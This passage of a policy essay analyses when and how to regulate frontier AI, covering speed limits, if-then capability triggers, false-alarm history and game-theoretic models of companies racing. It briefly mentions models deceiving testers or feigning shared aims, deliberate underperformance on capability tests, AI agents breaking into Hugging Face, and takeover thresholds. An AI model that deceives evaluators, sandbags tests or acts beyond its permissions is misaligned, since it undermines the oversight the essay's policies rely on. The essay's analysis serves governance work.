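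Below the limit, the company can develop the technology as it likes, guided by its own knowledge. At the limit it has to stop, however confident it has become. The limit must be firm because the regulator can't see how the company forms its opinions. In Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), *Robust Technology Regulation*, the worst case without a firm limit is a company whose optimism keeps growing but is never well founded. The company always sees just enough reason to take another step, and the possible harm to society is unbounded.

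A speed limit of this kind protects a regulator that doesn't know how a company learns or what it wants. In this model, it is also the only policy offering that protection that the regulator would still want to carry out when the time came, so it doesn't depend on promises. The regulator must be able to measure how far the technology has gone and enforce the limit. A regulator that can learn for itself can set a better limit, which makes expertise inside government more valuable. Of these models, this one comes closest to the pacing proposals of 2026, though it supports having a limit without providing a number.

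### Waiting for clearer evidence

People on both sides of the policy debate appeal to option value, but they disagree about which step is hard to undo. Supporters of early rules worry about the release of a dangerous model, while those who want to wait worry about regulation, which legislatures rarely repeal once officials and companies have organised themselves around it.

In *The Timing of AI Regulation* (Hyperdimensional, 2024), the policy writer Dean Ball argued for waiting. He opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to file safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. Ball accepted that future models might be dangerous and said he wouldn't be shocked if evidence of danger appeared soon. But he thought the evidence would lead to a more precise law, probably a federal one, and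 that passing a bill on speculation would set a bad precedent for other technologies.

He answered the worry about being too late by listing what a person would have to believe to share it. Models would have to leap from doing little harm to being able to cause a catastrophe. They would also have to be out of control, because their makers released them openly or guarded them badly, or because a malicious group built one. And governments would have to remain indifferent for the 6 to 18 months in which this happened. He found the leap plausible, but not all three together. He pointed out that American governments had taken control of much of daily life within weeks in 2020, and that federal law already allowed them to seize an AI company's computers in an emergency.

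His third condition is too strict, because a government can care a great deal and still be slow, as Australia was after the Medicare breach. The pandemic is also an awkward example for him, since governments did act within weeks and even that delay probably led to many deaths. It is also not enough for a late response to be unlikely. In the earlier example, it was still better to wait before deploying, even though the danger had only a one-in-ten chance of being real.

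His doubts about early legislation hold up better. SB 1047 would have covered models according to the computing power and money used to train them. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released a preview of o1 and a smaller version, which did better at mathematics and coding by reasoning for longer before answering. The smaller model would almost certainly have escaped the bill. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek produced a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the model it was based on, far below the bill's $100 million cutoff.

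### Rules that gather evidence

Ball's position had changed by the following year. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, sets out a structure for "preemptive risk regulation" of the most advanced systems. The rules would apply to the few companies that build such systems, perhaps those spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research, rather than to particular models or uses. A company changes more slowly than its models, so a rule aimed at the company should last longer. Such a rule can also cover dangers that don't belong to any one model, such as careless handling of secrets or an employee who sabotages safety systems.

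They argue that the main purpose of such rules, at least for now, is to find out how large the risks are. This answers the 2024 objection that nobody should regulate without evidence, because the public now depends on developers for most of that evidence. Rules on how models are used would come too late for some of the worst dangers. For example, a model may learn to deceive people during training, and its customers have little chance of noticing.

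Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the rules should be. They consider some disclosure requirements justified. They also describe, without endorsing, options ranging from a risk officer who reports to the company's board, to licences and constant inspections like those at a nuclear power plant. A regulator could therefore adopt their structure and still barely change how fast companies develop AI.

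*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states already have a legal duty to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction. It bases this duty on the right to life and the precautionary principle, which it treats as a general principle of international law. The precautionary principle holds that governments shouldn't postpone prevention for lack of full scientific certainty if delay may have irreversible consequences.

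If courts accepted the precautionary principle, governments could no longer cite uncertainty as a reason to do nothing. But lawyers still dispute what the principle requires, and it gives governments no way to determine which measure would lower the risk. A rule that slowed only the most careful developers might raise the risk. In its strictest form, the principle bans anything that nobody can prove safe, without accounting for the harm that the ban itself would do.

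### Preparing now and regulating later

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to avoid heavy rules on AI for now and build the ability to make good ones quickly. They reject both strict precaution and leaving AI to the market. Their premise is that AI might bring a change as large as the Industrial Revolution within ten years, and that nobody knows what form it would take. They argue that a technology with major military importance will eventually need some government oversight, and that hiring experts, setting up secure testing and writing flexible laws takes years, so governments that start only once the danger is obvious will probably be too late.

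Most of the measures Winter and Bullock recommend would be a light burden on companies. They want to revive something like a rule that the Biden administration proposed, which would have required about five developers to email test results and security details to a federal office every few months. They would add audits, government testing and protection for employees who report serious dangers. Currently, an employee may see a danger that breaks no law. Winter and Bullock's example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities. Releasing a model like that without warning anybody would probably have been legal.

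They also want a reserve of private experts whom the government could call on in an emergency, and definitions that an agency can update without a new law. In 2023 Congress passed only 27 bills that became law, so a plan that requires Congress to act quickly is weak. For the same reason, they oppose a broad federal ban on state AI laws before federal laws exist. Such a ban would remove the rules that legislators are able to pass.

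Preparation can be worth a lot even if it restricts nobody. In the earlier example, suppose that a year of testing has only a 30 percent chance of catching a dangerous system. Waiting is then worth 2.1, less than the average result of 3 from deploying at once, so the company should deploy. If better laboratories and inspectors raise that chance to 60 percent, waiting is worth 3.9. The company should then wait, and the investment has improved its average result by 0.9.

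Winter and Bullock go too far when they say governments should spend almost any amount on this. By their reasoning, even a measure with a 95 percent chance of being wasted would pay for itself a thousand times over. Such reasoning could justify nearly any programme, and it doesn't help a ministry choose between programmes when qualified staff are limited.

A more serious objection is that a government might misuse the powers it builds up. The paper leaves wider emergency powers off its list for this reason, citing the dispute in which the American government appeared to use wartime authorities to punish Anthropic over a contract. But a government would need emergency powers to stop a runaway system within days. Without them, it might see the danger in time and still have to wait for the legislature.

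The essay appeared in April 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. It accepts that preparation will no longer be enough once transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing, and many people would now say that both are true.

Measures that produce information seem well justified on any of these views, since even opponents of limits need evidence that limits are unnecessary. Binding limits are harder to judge in general. In the models, it is better to release the system and watch it closely if the harm appears only in use and people can reverse it. Testing before release is better if the harm is permanent and tests can find it. If the danger could arise during the tests themselves, rules are needed before testing starts, without the evidence that the tests would provide.

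### Which early work keeps its value

Researchers and officials who want to prepare also have to decide what to do first. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord explained that some work is better done late because the distant future is harder to predict. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may find that it addressed the wrong problem, or that other researchers would have solved it anyway with better tools. Ord thought that specific research done decades ahead could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

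Other work is worth more if it comes early. Changing course is an example, because people heading in the wrong direction waste less effort if they find out sooner. The same is true of training, which improves all the work that follows, and of efforts that build on themselves. Ord suggested that an hour spent early on recruiting others to the cause might produce a hundred hours of work later, and that using labour now for growth or for setting a better course could plausibly multiply its value by ten. He also warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

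Some work also has to happen in order. Builders can't start the second floor of a tower before the first, however many builders there are. If safety depends on a long series of discoveries, an early start is worth more than a larger team later. Ord was less sure of this effect than of the others, and noted that the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most.

He concluded that people should spend the next decade mostly on setting direction, building skills and growing, and leave most of the specific research until later. That conclusion depended on having plenty of time. In the surveys he used, the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, while the median leading researcher gave the same chance by 2050. From those dates, he estimated that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away.

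That premise looks much weaker now that the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect fully automated coding within a few years. Nearsightedness matters less over such a short period, because researchers can study systems that resemble the dangerous ones. Growth also has less time to compound. A group that grows by 10 percent a year is 17 times as large after 30 years, but only a third larger after three. By Ord's reasoning, people who expect short timelines should therefore move most of their effort into specific research and practical safeguards now.

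Short timelines make it more urgent to start work whose steps have to happen in order. A government that wants working audits has to hire people who understand the models, learn from those hires what to measure, write standards, and then train auditors to apply them. If each step takes six months, the first audit comes two years after the start, and extra money in the second year won't bring it forward by much.

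Setting direction still comes first, but it may deserve weeks instead of years. Recruitment and general training lose the most value, since the new people may arrive after the important decisions. Both would still be very valuable if AI progress slowed, so someone who is unsure whether there are three years left or thirty has reason to divide their effort between the two possibilities. Work that would be needed in three years and takes nearly that long to finish can't wait.

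## Choosing the signal that starts the response

A government or company that has prepared its response still has to decide when to use it. If it leaves that decision until danger appears, it will have to judge the evidence while people who stand to lose money press it to wait. An if-then commitment settles the question in advance by naming a trigger, meaning an observable condition, and the response that starts when the condition comes true. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) uses capabilities as triggers, so if an AI model can do a certain dangerous thing, certain protections must be in place. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes a stricter version, in which developers must halt until they have those protections.

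People who disagree about how soon AI will be dangerous can still agree to such a rule, because it restricts nobody until the capability arrives. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six future capabilities that could deserve such commitments. A trigger can also be an incident. The newsletter Transformer describes an expert proposal for a blueprint that would match candidate policies to possible events in advance. These events include demonstrated harms as well as new capabilities.

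An incident is more convincing than a test result, but some incidents come too late to be useful. The AI Futures Project ran into this problem when it tried to say when an AI takeover becomes irreversible. Everyone would recognise a billion deaths, but governments might have lost the power to intervene long before that. An earlier sign, such as a chief executive who can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, leaves more time to act but is vaguer and harder to agree on.

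Even a trigger that people agree on may not work when the time comes. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* asks what commitment a careful person would have written in 2020. One plausible trigger was an AI that behaves deceptively or pretends to share its developers' aims. Models have now done this or come close, so the essay argues that companies should act as if they had made the commitment and pause. This is a good way to test whether people have moved the line as AI approached it. But the trigger may have been a bad one, because it specifies a kind of behaviour but not how much of it would be dangerous. A model that deceives its testers in an experiment may be able to do very little harm outside it. Developers who had stopped at the first case would also have lost the chance to study the behaviour in stronger models.

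### Two calculations behind a trigger

The first calculation compares the cost of acting with the harm it would prevent. A regulator should act when

p × B > C

where p is the probability that the danger is real, B is the loss that acting would avoid if it is, and C is the cost of acting. If a precaution costs 1 unit and would avoid 20 (both numbers are invented), the regulator should act once the probability passes 5 percent. Near that point, 19 alarms out of 20 will be false. The policy is still right, but after a dozen false alarms the regulator may have trouble persuading anyone of that.

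The same calculation shows how accurate a test has to be. Suppose that 20 models in every 1,000 are dangerous, and a test flags 90 percent of the dangerous ones and 10 percent of the safe ones. It flags 18 dangerous models and 98 safe ones, so a flagged model has about a 16 percent chance of being dangerous. That is enough to justify the precaution that costs 1 unit, but a precaution that costs 5 units would require a probability above 25 percent, so the regulator should not take it on this test alone. If a second, independent test of the same quality also flagged the model, the probability would rise to 62 percent. Regulators can therefore start low-cost responses on weak evidence, but should usually wait for confirmation before starting expensive ones, if there is time to get it.

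The second calculation deals with time. A response that starts when a model reaches the dangerous level arrives too late by the whole of the response lag. The trigger has to sit below the danger level by as much as capability will grow during the lag:

trigger level = danger level × 2^(−L/d)

If capability doubles every four months and the response takes effect eight months after the trigger, capability doubles twice in the meantime, so the trigger belongs at a quarter of the danger level.

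| Response lag | Trigger, as a share of the danger level, if capability doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 50% | 67% |
| 8 months | 25% | 45% |
| 12 months | 13% | 30% |
| 18 months | 4% | 17% |

The lag has to include the time between tests. If a regulator tests models every three months, a model may cross the line the day after a test, so an eight-month lag can last up to 11 months and the trigger drops to 15 percent.

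A mistake about the doubling time can make the response early or late. If a regulator with an eight-month lag assumes a doubling time of four months and it is actually seven, the response takes effect six months before the danger arrives. If the regulator assumes seven months and it is actually four, the response comes about three and a half months late. Whether acting early is worse than acting late depends on the cost of the precaution and on whether the harm is permanent. If the harm can't be undone, it makes sense to assume the shorter doubling time.

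The danger level is usually a guess too. Suppose experts place it somewhere between systems that can do a week's work (40 hours) and systems that can do a month's work (160 hours). With the eight-month lag, the trigger should be at 10 hours if the lower figure is right and 40 hours if the higher one is. These triggers are two doublings, or eight months, apart, so the lower one means up to eight extra months of precaution, while the higher one could make the response eight months late.

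### Thresholds in practice

OpenAI's classification of its own models gives a rough idea of how much time separates one threshold from the next. In its February 2026 *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, OpenAI treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution. About seven months later, on September 1, *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the next level, "Critical".

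A regulator who had started preparing for Critical models on the day of the first High classification would have had to finish in less than seven months. Few governments are that fast, and the audits in the Illinois law will take more than twice as long to begin. One interval at one company can't establish a general rate, and nobody has measured the distance between the two levels. But the interval is a reason not to use the last threshold before the dangerous one as the signal to begin writing a law.

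The Critical classification started a limited response inside OpenAI. The company restricted the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and, on September 3, began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. A threshold like this changes who can use a model and under what safeguards, but it doesn't necessarily slow development. OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face before the classification, so a trigger based on incidents would have started a response about seven weeks earlier.

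Company thresholds are also weak because the company can change them, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. A trigger written into law is harder to abandon, but legislators would have to set its level knowing less about the models than the companies do.

Some triggers are too high to measure reliably. METR, which measures task length, warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If the danger began at 160 hours, the eight-month lag would put the trigger at 40 hours, well above that limit. A trigger of 10 hours would be measurable, but METR had already put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. By the spring of 2026, models had passed every trigger on this measure that a regulator could measure reliably.

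METR could extend the range by writing longer tasks, but it would have to time skilled people on them, which takes a month for a month-long task. The AI Futures Project suggests using a score that combines many tests, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, and including some private tests that companies can't prepare for. A combined score can measure more capable models before it reaches its ceiling. But it is a weaker measure of any particular danger, since a model could gain points in mathematics without getting better at hacking.

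Developers may also make their models underperform on purpose if a high score brings tighter limits. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks to see whether hidden ability appears, and by having AI auditors search the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance. These checks require much more access than running a test from outside.

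Regulators can also reverse the burden of proof, so that the trigger goes off unless someone can show that the model is below the risk threshold. OpenAI came close to this in August, when it said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical and paused internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls. This rule works even when measurement fails, and it gives companies a reason to pay for better tests. It will also produce more false alarms, because many harmless models will be hard to prove harmless.

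### When to start pacing

The AI Futures Project would begin aggressive pacing no later than roughly the Automated Coder milestone, which it defines as the point at which companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up using AI. This point is hard to observe because no company will make that choice just to inform a regulator. Officials would need to agree beforehand on a substitute, such as the share of engineering work that AI completes without human correction.

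The group also wants the response to be working by the time the milestone is reached. If aggressive pacing took eight months to set up after the Automated Coder arrived, it would take effect almost halfway through the 18-month takeoff in the group's example. A simple pause needs little preparation, but a limit on risk would need trained assessors with access to the companies, so its trigger would have to come much earlier.

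The members disagree about whether to start aggressive pacing now, partly because their median forecasts for the Automated Coder differ. With an eight-month lag, a member who expects it during 2027 should want the process to begin between May 2026 and April 2027. A member who expects it during 2030 could wait about three years longer, but even that member should hesitate to plan around the median, because there is a 50 percent chance that it comes sooner. All members agree that if the Automated Coder is very near, aggressive pacing should start immediately.

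Starting the response early mostly lengthens the period before the Automated Coder, and lengthens takeoff by less. The group believes the risk is concentrated late in takeoff, in which case an early start helps less than it would if much of the risk came from systems weaker than an Automated Coder.

If American companies slow down early and use the time to improve their security, they could have a larger lead over China at the dangerous levels of capability than if they had continued at full speed. They currently can't protect their models from a determined state, so racing ahead may give China stronger models to steal. But if they slow down without improving their security, they would use up months that might be more valuable later, and China could still steal their models.

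The practical reasons for starting early seem stronger the slower and less experienced governments are. The trial the group wants now could, for example, require companies to devote 5 to 20 percent of their computing power to safety research that they publish. It would reveal problems with the rules before anyone depended on them. It would also shorten the lag, so the more expensive measures could be triggered later.

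### False alarms and missed alarms

Anyone who sets triggers early should expect some false alarms. Past regulation might show how often these happen and how much harm they do. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the best-known collection of past cases, including leaded petrol and the mercury poisoning at Minamata Bay in Japan. But most of its cases are missed alarms, in which warnings existed and nobody took preventive action.

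This can't show that missed alarms are more common than false ones, because the editors were looking for missed alarms. They invited industry representatives to submit cases of needless precaution for the first volume (2001), but received no suitable ones. To fill this gap, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the second volume, compiled 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. The cases came from searching the literature for phrases such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and from interviewing experts from industry, universities and campaign groups.

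They then applied a strict definition to each case: a regulator had to have acted on a suspected risk, and later evidence had to show with "high confidence" that the activity did not pose it. They looked for this evidence first from international scientific panels, then from national ones, and used individual studies if there was nothing better. Only four of the 88 cases met the definition. About a third turned out to be real risks, and in another third the science was still unsettled. In most of the rest, regulators had never acted, critics had looked at only one of several dangers, or a precaution had replaced one risk with another.

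Hansen and Tickner's evidence supports the conclusion that critics of regulation often call something a false alarm when it wasn't one. It does not support their broader conclusion that false alarms are rare and that the fear of them is misplaced. Most of their list came from a small number of books and articles, several by opponents of regulation. Four out of 88 is not the rate at which precaution fails, because nobody counted all the precautionary rules that governments adopted over the same period.

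The definition also keeps the count low. A critical article published by Cambridge Network objects that Hansen and Tickner judged when confidence was high enough, and that a scare can't count unless it led to regulation. Both objections are fair, although the article is hostile to the agency in general. Proving that something is harmless is very hard. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the international agency that classifies causes of cancer had listed just one substance as probably not carcinogenic. If all the unsettled cases proved harmless, the number of false alarms could rise from four to more than thirty.

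One of the four confirmed cases is especially useful for choosing a trigger. In January 1976, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of swine flu that resembled the strain behind the 1918 pandemic, and one died. Every new strain experts knew of had caused a major epidemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate the entire population of about 200 million. The pandemic never came, and officials suspended the programme in December after reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. By then, about 40 million people had received the vaccine.

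The government spent over $100 million on the programme, the states spent about $24 million, and the lawsuits probably cost another $100 million. The 1968 flu pandemic killed 33,000 people in the country and cost it $3.9 billion. Assuming vaccination would have prevented half of a similar financial loss, going ahead is justified by the first calculation once the chance of a pandemic is above 11 percent, even at the programme's final cost and without counting lives saved. Hansen and Tickner think the decision was not obviously wrong even in hindsight.

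The government used one signal to start two very different steps. Producing the vaccine was fairly cheap and hurt nobody, while injecting it put every recipient at some risk. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an outbreak. The director of the Center for Disease Control and a few colleagues reportedly rejected this because distribution would take too long. Distribution had been too slow in the 1957 pandemic, when only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before the massive outbreaks began. Waiting for a second signal works only if that signal precedes the outbreak by at least the time distribution takes. The government could have made waiting safer by paying for faster distribution, and it could have given more weight to a British study in which the virus caused only minor symptoms in volunteers.

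An AI regulator could separate the steps in the same way. It might hire auditors and test a pause after a first trigger, then start the pause after a second, better supported one. This reduces the harm from a false alarm without slowing the later response.

False alarms about AI may be harder to recognise than the 1976 swine flu alarm, which was clearly false once the flu season ended. If companies pause and no catastrophe follows, supporters will say the pause worked and opponents will say it was never needed. The policy therefore needs to include a way to check whether the alarm was justified, such as testing the suspected model under tight containment during the pause.

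### Would a serious accident start a response?

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a serious but limited accident probably wouldn't persuade everyone to slow down, although many people expect it to succeed where forecasts can't. The paper models two sides, such as the United States and China, each deciding whether to deploy a very powerful AI before the other does.

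Let V be the value of the AI, π the probability that it is safe, D the loss each side suffers in a catastrophe, and I the cost of deploying. The second side gets a share s of the benefit. The side that deploys first, the leader, can expect

(1 − s)πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the other, the follower, can expect

sπV − (1 − π)D

Each side wants to go first when the leader's payoff is higher. The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, appears in both payoffs, so it drops out of the comparison. Both sides will race once V is above

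I / ((1 − 2s)π)

which doesn't depend on D at all. The following figures use invented values of 1 for the cost of deploying and 50 percent for the chance that the AI is safe, and the follower gets nothing.

| Loss to each side in a catastrophe | Value at which the sides race to deploy | Value at which deploying pays for the leader | Value at which it pays for both sides together |
|---|---|---|---|
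| 100 | 2 | 102 | 202 |
| 200 | 2 | 202 | 402 |

Tan calls the gap between the second and third columns the "suicide region", where each side deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. A bigger catastrophe widens the gap because it raises the value needed to justify the risk but does not make anyone wait.

In this model, an accident that convinces people that D is larger therefore changes nothing. An accident might also lower their estimate of π, which would have some effect. But if π fell from 50 to 25 percent, the racing threshold would only rise from 2 to 4, still far too low to stop a race for a valuable prize. An accident can even make matters worse if each side believes it is the more careful one. Suppose one side thinks its own AI has a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 40 percent chance. With D at 100, that side would want to deploy first even if the AI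 were worth nothing, just to prevent its rival from deploying.

The result comes from the assumption that a side that waits will still face its rival's AI, with the same risk of ruin. Ruin falls equally on both sides, and the winner takes nearly everything. Tan defends this as a description of a race already under way, in which the other side will accelerate by default. But it leaves out the possibility that if one side waits, the other will too.

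Adding that possibility to the same payoffs changes the answer. Suppose the AI is worth 50 and D is 100. A side that deploys first expects −26, a side that follows expects −50, and if neither deploys, both get 0. Waiting is then better unless a side thinks its rival is more than 52 percent likely to deploy. If an accident raises D to 200, that threshold rises to 76 percent. Each side must then be much surer that the other will deploy before racing makes sense, so a warning can slow the race. In a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), which Tan discusses, mutual restraint is likewise stable when the cost of misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. The disagreement is about whether rivals can still believe each other.

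Tan allows that an accident could matter if it led governments to change the payoffs. They could make a developer deposit a large sum, which it would forfeit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be 2D, twice one side's loss, to make the leader as cautious as both sides together would want. Nobody could deposit that much against a global catastrophe, although smaller deposits would still help. Governments could also agree to share the benefits. In the first row of the example, the follower would need to receive about 49.5 percent of them.

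The events after July 2026 don't fit either the hopeful view or the strict version of the model very well. The attack on Hugging Face was roughly the kind of limited accident people had in mind, though far less destructive than a financial crash or a power failure. Companies did slow down, even while competing. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and more in September, after further trouble with its own agents, and Anthropic delayed training its next model without being prompted by an incident. This may be partly because an accident harms the company responsible more than its rivals. OpenAI alone had to answer to a parliamentary inquiry and pay for an enormous search of its records, so those harms don't cancel out between competitors.

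Governments did less to change the race. Australia accepted mandatory incident reporting, which should shorten the next delay but doesn't limit anyone's speed. In the United States, a legislated slowdown and a ban on superintelligence were still only proposals at the end of November. OpenAI had begun releasing its first Critical model less than eight weeks after the attack started. These events can't settle whether the theoretical model is right, because it concerns a final deployment that decides everything, and nothing in 2026 came near that. They show that an accident can make individual companies pause for weeks or months without producing a rule that binds their competitors.

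## What one company or one country achieves by slowing down alone

The companies that paused in 2026 did so one at a time, while their competitors were free to carry on. How much a lone pause improves safety depends on how those competitors react. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) places three rival companies in the 18-month takeoff scenario from his other papers, with its 75 percent risk, and calculates how fast each would choose to go.

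### Why competitors go faster than they would under a common rule

Each of the three companies in the model chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. One company eventually wins a commercial prize worth half the value of the industry. Finishing takeoff a year before a rival multiplies a company's odds of beating that rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any company ruins all three.

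Suppose that one company considers slowing down enough to arrive a month later. Let V be the value of a month, here the cumulative hazard that the industry would save if all three arrived a month later. Only a third of the hazard comes from this company's models, so its own delay saves V/3. It also loses 0.25 percent of its expected value because the money comes later, and another 2.5 percent because its chance of winning the prize drops. It accepts the delay only if

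V/3 > 0.25% + 2.5%

which means V has to be above about 8.3 percent, or 0.083 of cumulative hazard. A common rule, meaning one limit on speed that binds every competitor at once, delays all three together. The hazard then falls by the whole of V and nobody's odds change, so the only loss is the 0.25 percent. If V is anywhere between 0.25 and 8.3 percent, all three companies would be better off with the delay, but none of them will take it alone.

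With N companies, the general condition for a racing company is

V > N × r + (N − 1) × κ × π

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. If V is higher when companies put more into research, as it is in the baseline, a higher threshold means a faster race.

| Case | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
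|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that delays takeoff by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule in the second row earns the companies the most money. Although it includes only their own losses in a catastrophe, it makes takeoff almost four times as long. A research share of 0.06 percent is close to a full stop at first. Takeoff ends only because computing power keeps doubling every six months and is nearly 3,000 times as large after 69 months.

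Competing for the prize and sharing the danger make each other's effects worse. If speed didn't affect who won the prize, the companies would put 0.33 percent of their computing power into research and the risk would be 12 percent. If they still competed for the prize but each bore the full danger of its own research, the risk would be 33 percent. The companies race at 50 percent only when both conditions hold, because a company that bears a third of the danger in effect gives every gain from speed three times the weight.

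Gan finds that complete openness would remove both causes. If every company published its capability findings at once, no company could get ahead, and each company's research would advance all the models equally. Companies would then choose the same pace that a common rule would set, even without the rule. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals, so this finding is more useful as an explanation of the race than as a policy.

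### Where the model stops fitting

Nobody has measured how much AI companies gain by arriving first. Gan assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into research, then solved for the strength of the prize, κ, that would make them do so. The model therefore shows how strong the prize would have to be to cause the race, but not whether it does.

No value of κ works in some cases, such as when the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 percent. At a risk of 10 percent, an extra month saves only 0.63 percent of hazard, while the companies would demand 0.75 percent even if there were no prize to win. They would go past a 50 percent research share simply because the danger seemed small and most of it fell on others. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, so anyone who accepts those estimates can't use the baseline figures.

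The fit also fails if takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, if a year's pause at the start would still leave the risk above about 49 percent, or if state hazard makes up more than about 79 percent of the total. A failed fit doesn't mean that companies would hold back. When Gan kept κ at its original value and shortened takeoff to 9 or 12 months, the companies put 95 percent of their computing power into research, the most the model allows.

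Between these extremes, the results point in the same direction but are smaller. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent. The companies' threshold for accepting a month's delay is then about seven times the common rule's, compared with 33 times in the baseline.

### What one company's restraint achieves

Gan then holds one company to a lower research share and lets the other two respond. The fourth column below comes from applying his formula for the prize to the resulting arrival dates.

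| Restrained company's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Restrained company's chance of the prize | Chance of catastrophe if all three did the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 33% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 19% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 14% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 1% | 6% |

A company that slows down alone achieves 27 to 30 percent of the risk reduction that the same limit would achieve if it applied to everyone. If the numbers were right, slowing down alone would still be worth more than almost any other safety measure, because it would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 57 percent.

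In Gan's model, a company's expected value is the chance of no catastrophe, times a discount for late arrival, times the sum of the company's value and its share of the prize. By that formula, a company that drops to 0.06 percent loses about a fifth of its expected value, while each rival's more than doubles because the danger is lower and one competitor has almost dropped out. If all three slowed down together, the expected value of each would more than triple. Directors who fully accept the case for slowing down could therefore still conclude that their shareholders should leave it to another company.

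Gan finds that when one company slows down slightly from the starting point, its rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. With N companies, rivals also slow down if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value of a company without it, and speed up if it is smaller. With three companies the threshold is 3, exactly the ratio Gan assumes, so a small slowdown by one doesn't change the others' behaviour. The threshold rises to 8 with four companies and 15 with five, so the more companies there are, the more likely rivals are to speed up when one slows down.

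A promise by all three to adopt the common pace would not hold either, because each would gain by breaking it.

### When rivals might slow down too

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) is more hopeful about slowing down alone. In its model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. Here too, splitting an industry among more companies makes the race faster and more dangerous. Above a certain number of companies, they race even though each expects to lose by reaching AGI, much as the two sides do in Tan's model. But if one company can convincingly commit to caution, its competitors should slow down as well, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A policy that a company can rewrite whenever it falls behind is a weak commitment, so it is less likely to convince them.

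Gan's companies choose their pace once and never react to what the others have actually done. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two companies change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and there is no danger as long as neither company's models get ahead of it. Beyond that point a disaster may come at any moment and end both companies' profits for good. What happens depends on how the hazard of racing compares with two cutoffs:

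(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the fastest possible development. Each company's profits grow at rate α as its own models improve and shrink at rate β as its rival's do. The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth the companies get if both race instead of keeping pace with safety. The upper cutoff is the extra profit growth a company gets by racing when its rival will race regardless.

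| Hazard of racing | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below the lower cutoff | Racing lasts, and lasting restraint is impossible |
| Between the cutoffs | Either racing or restraint can last |
| Above the upper cutoff | Restraint can last, and racing regardless of the danger cannot |

When the hazard is between the two cutoffs, each company does what it expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with cutoffs of 0.5 and 1 and a hazard of 0.9. A leader that slows down while its rival races on gets 0.3396 for each unit of its current profits, only 1.5 percent less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing too. Slowing down would be the more profitable choice if the rival would stop once it caught up. In this range, a company could do some good just by changing what its competitors expect.

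Restraint is also harder to sustain once AI capabilities are far ahead of safety. A leader would then have to wait so long for safety to catch up, and face so much danger in the meantime, that it would prefer to keep racing. This is a reason to seek restraint early, however productive safety research is.

Secrecy also makes restraint harder. If companies see each other's models only after a fixed lag, a company can race unseen for that long and build a lead its rival can't take back. With the example's values and a constant hazard, the formula in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* puts the longest lag that restraint can survive at 0.09 units of time for a hazard of 0.6, 0.35 for 0.8, and 0.61 for 0.9. At hazards above the upper cutoff, restraint can survive any lag. The units are arbitrary and don't convert into months, but the tolerable lag shrinks quickly as the danger falls.

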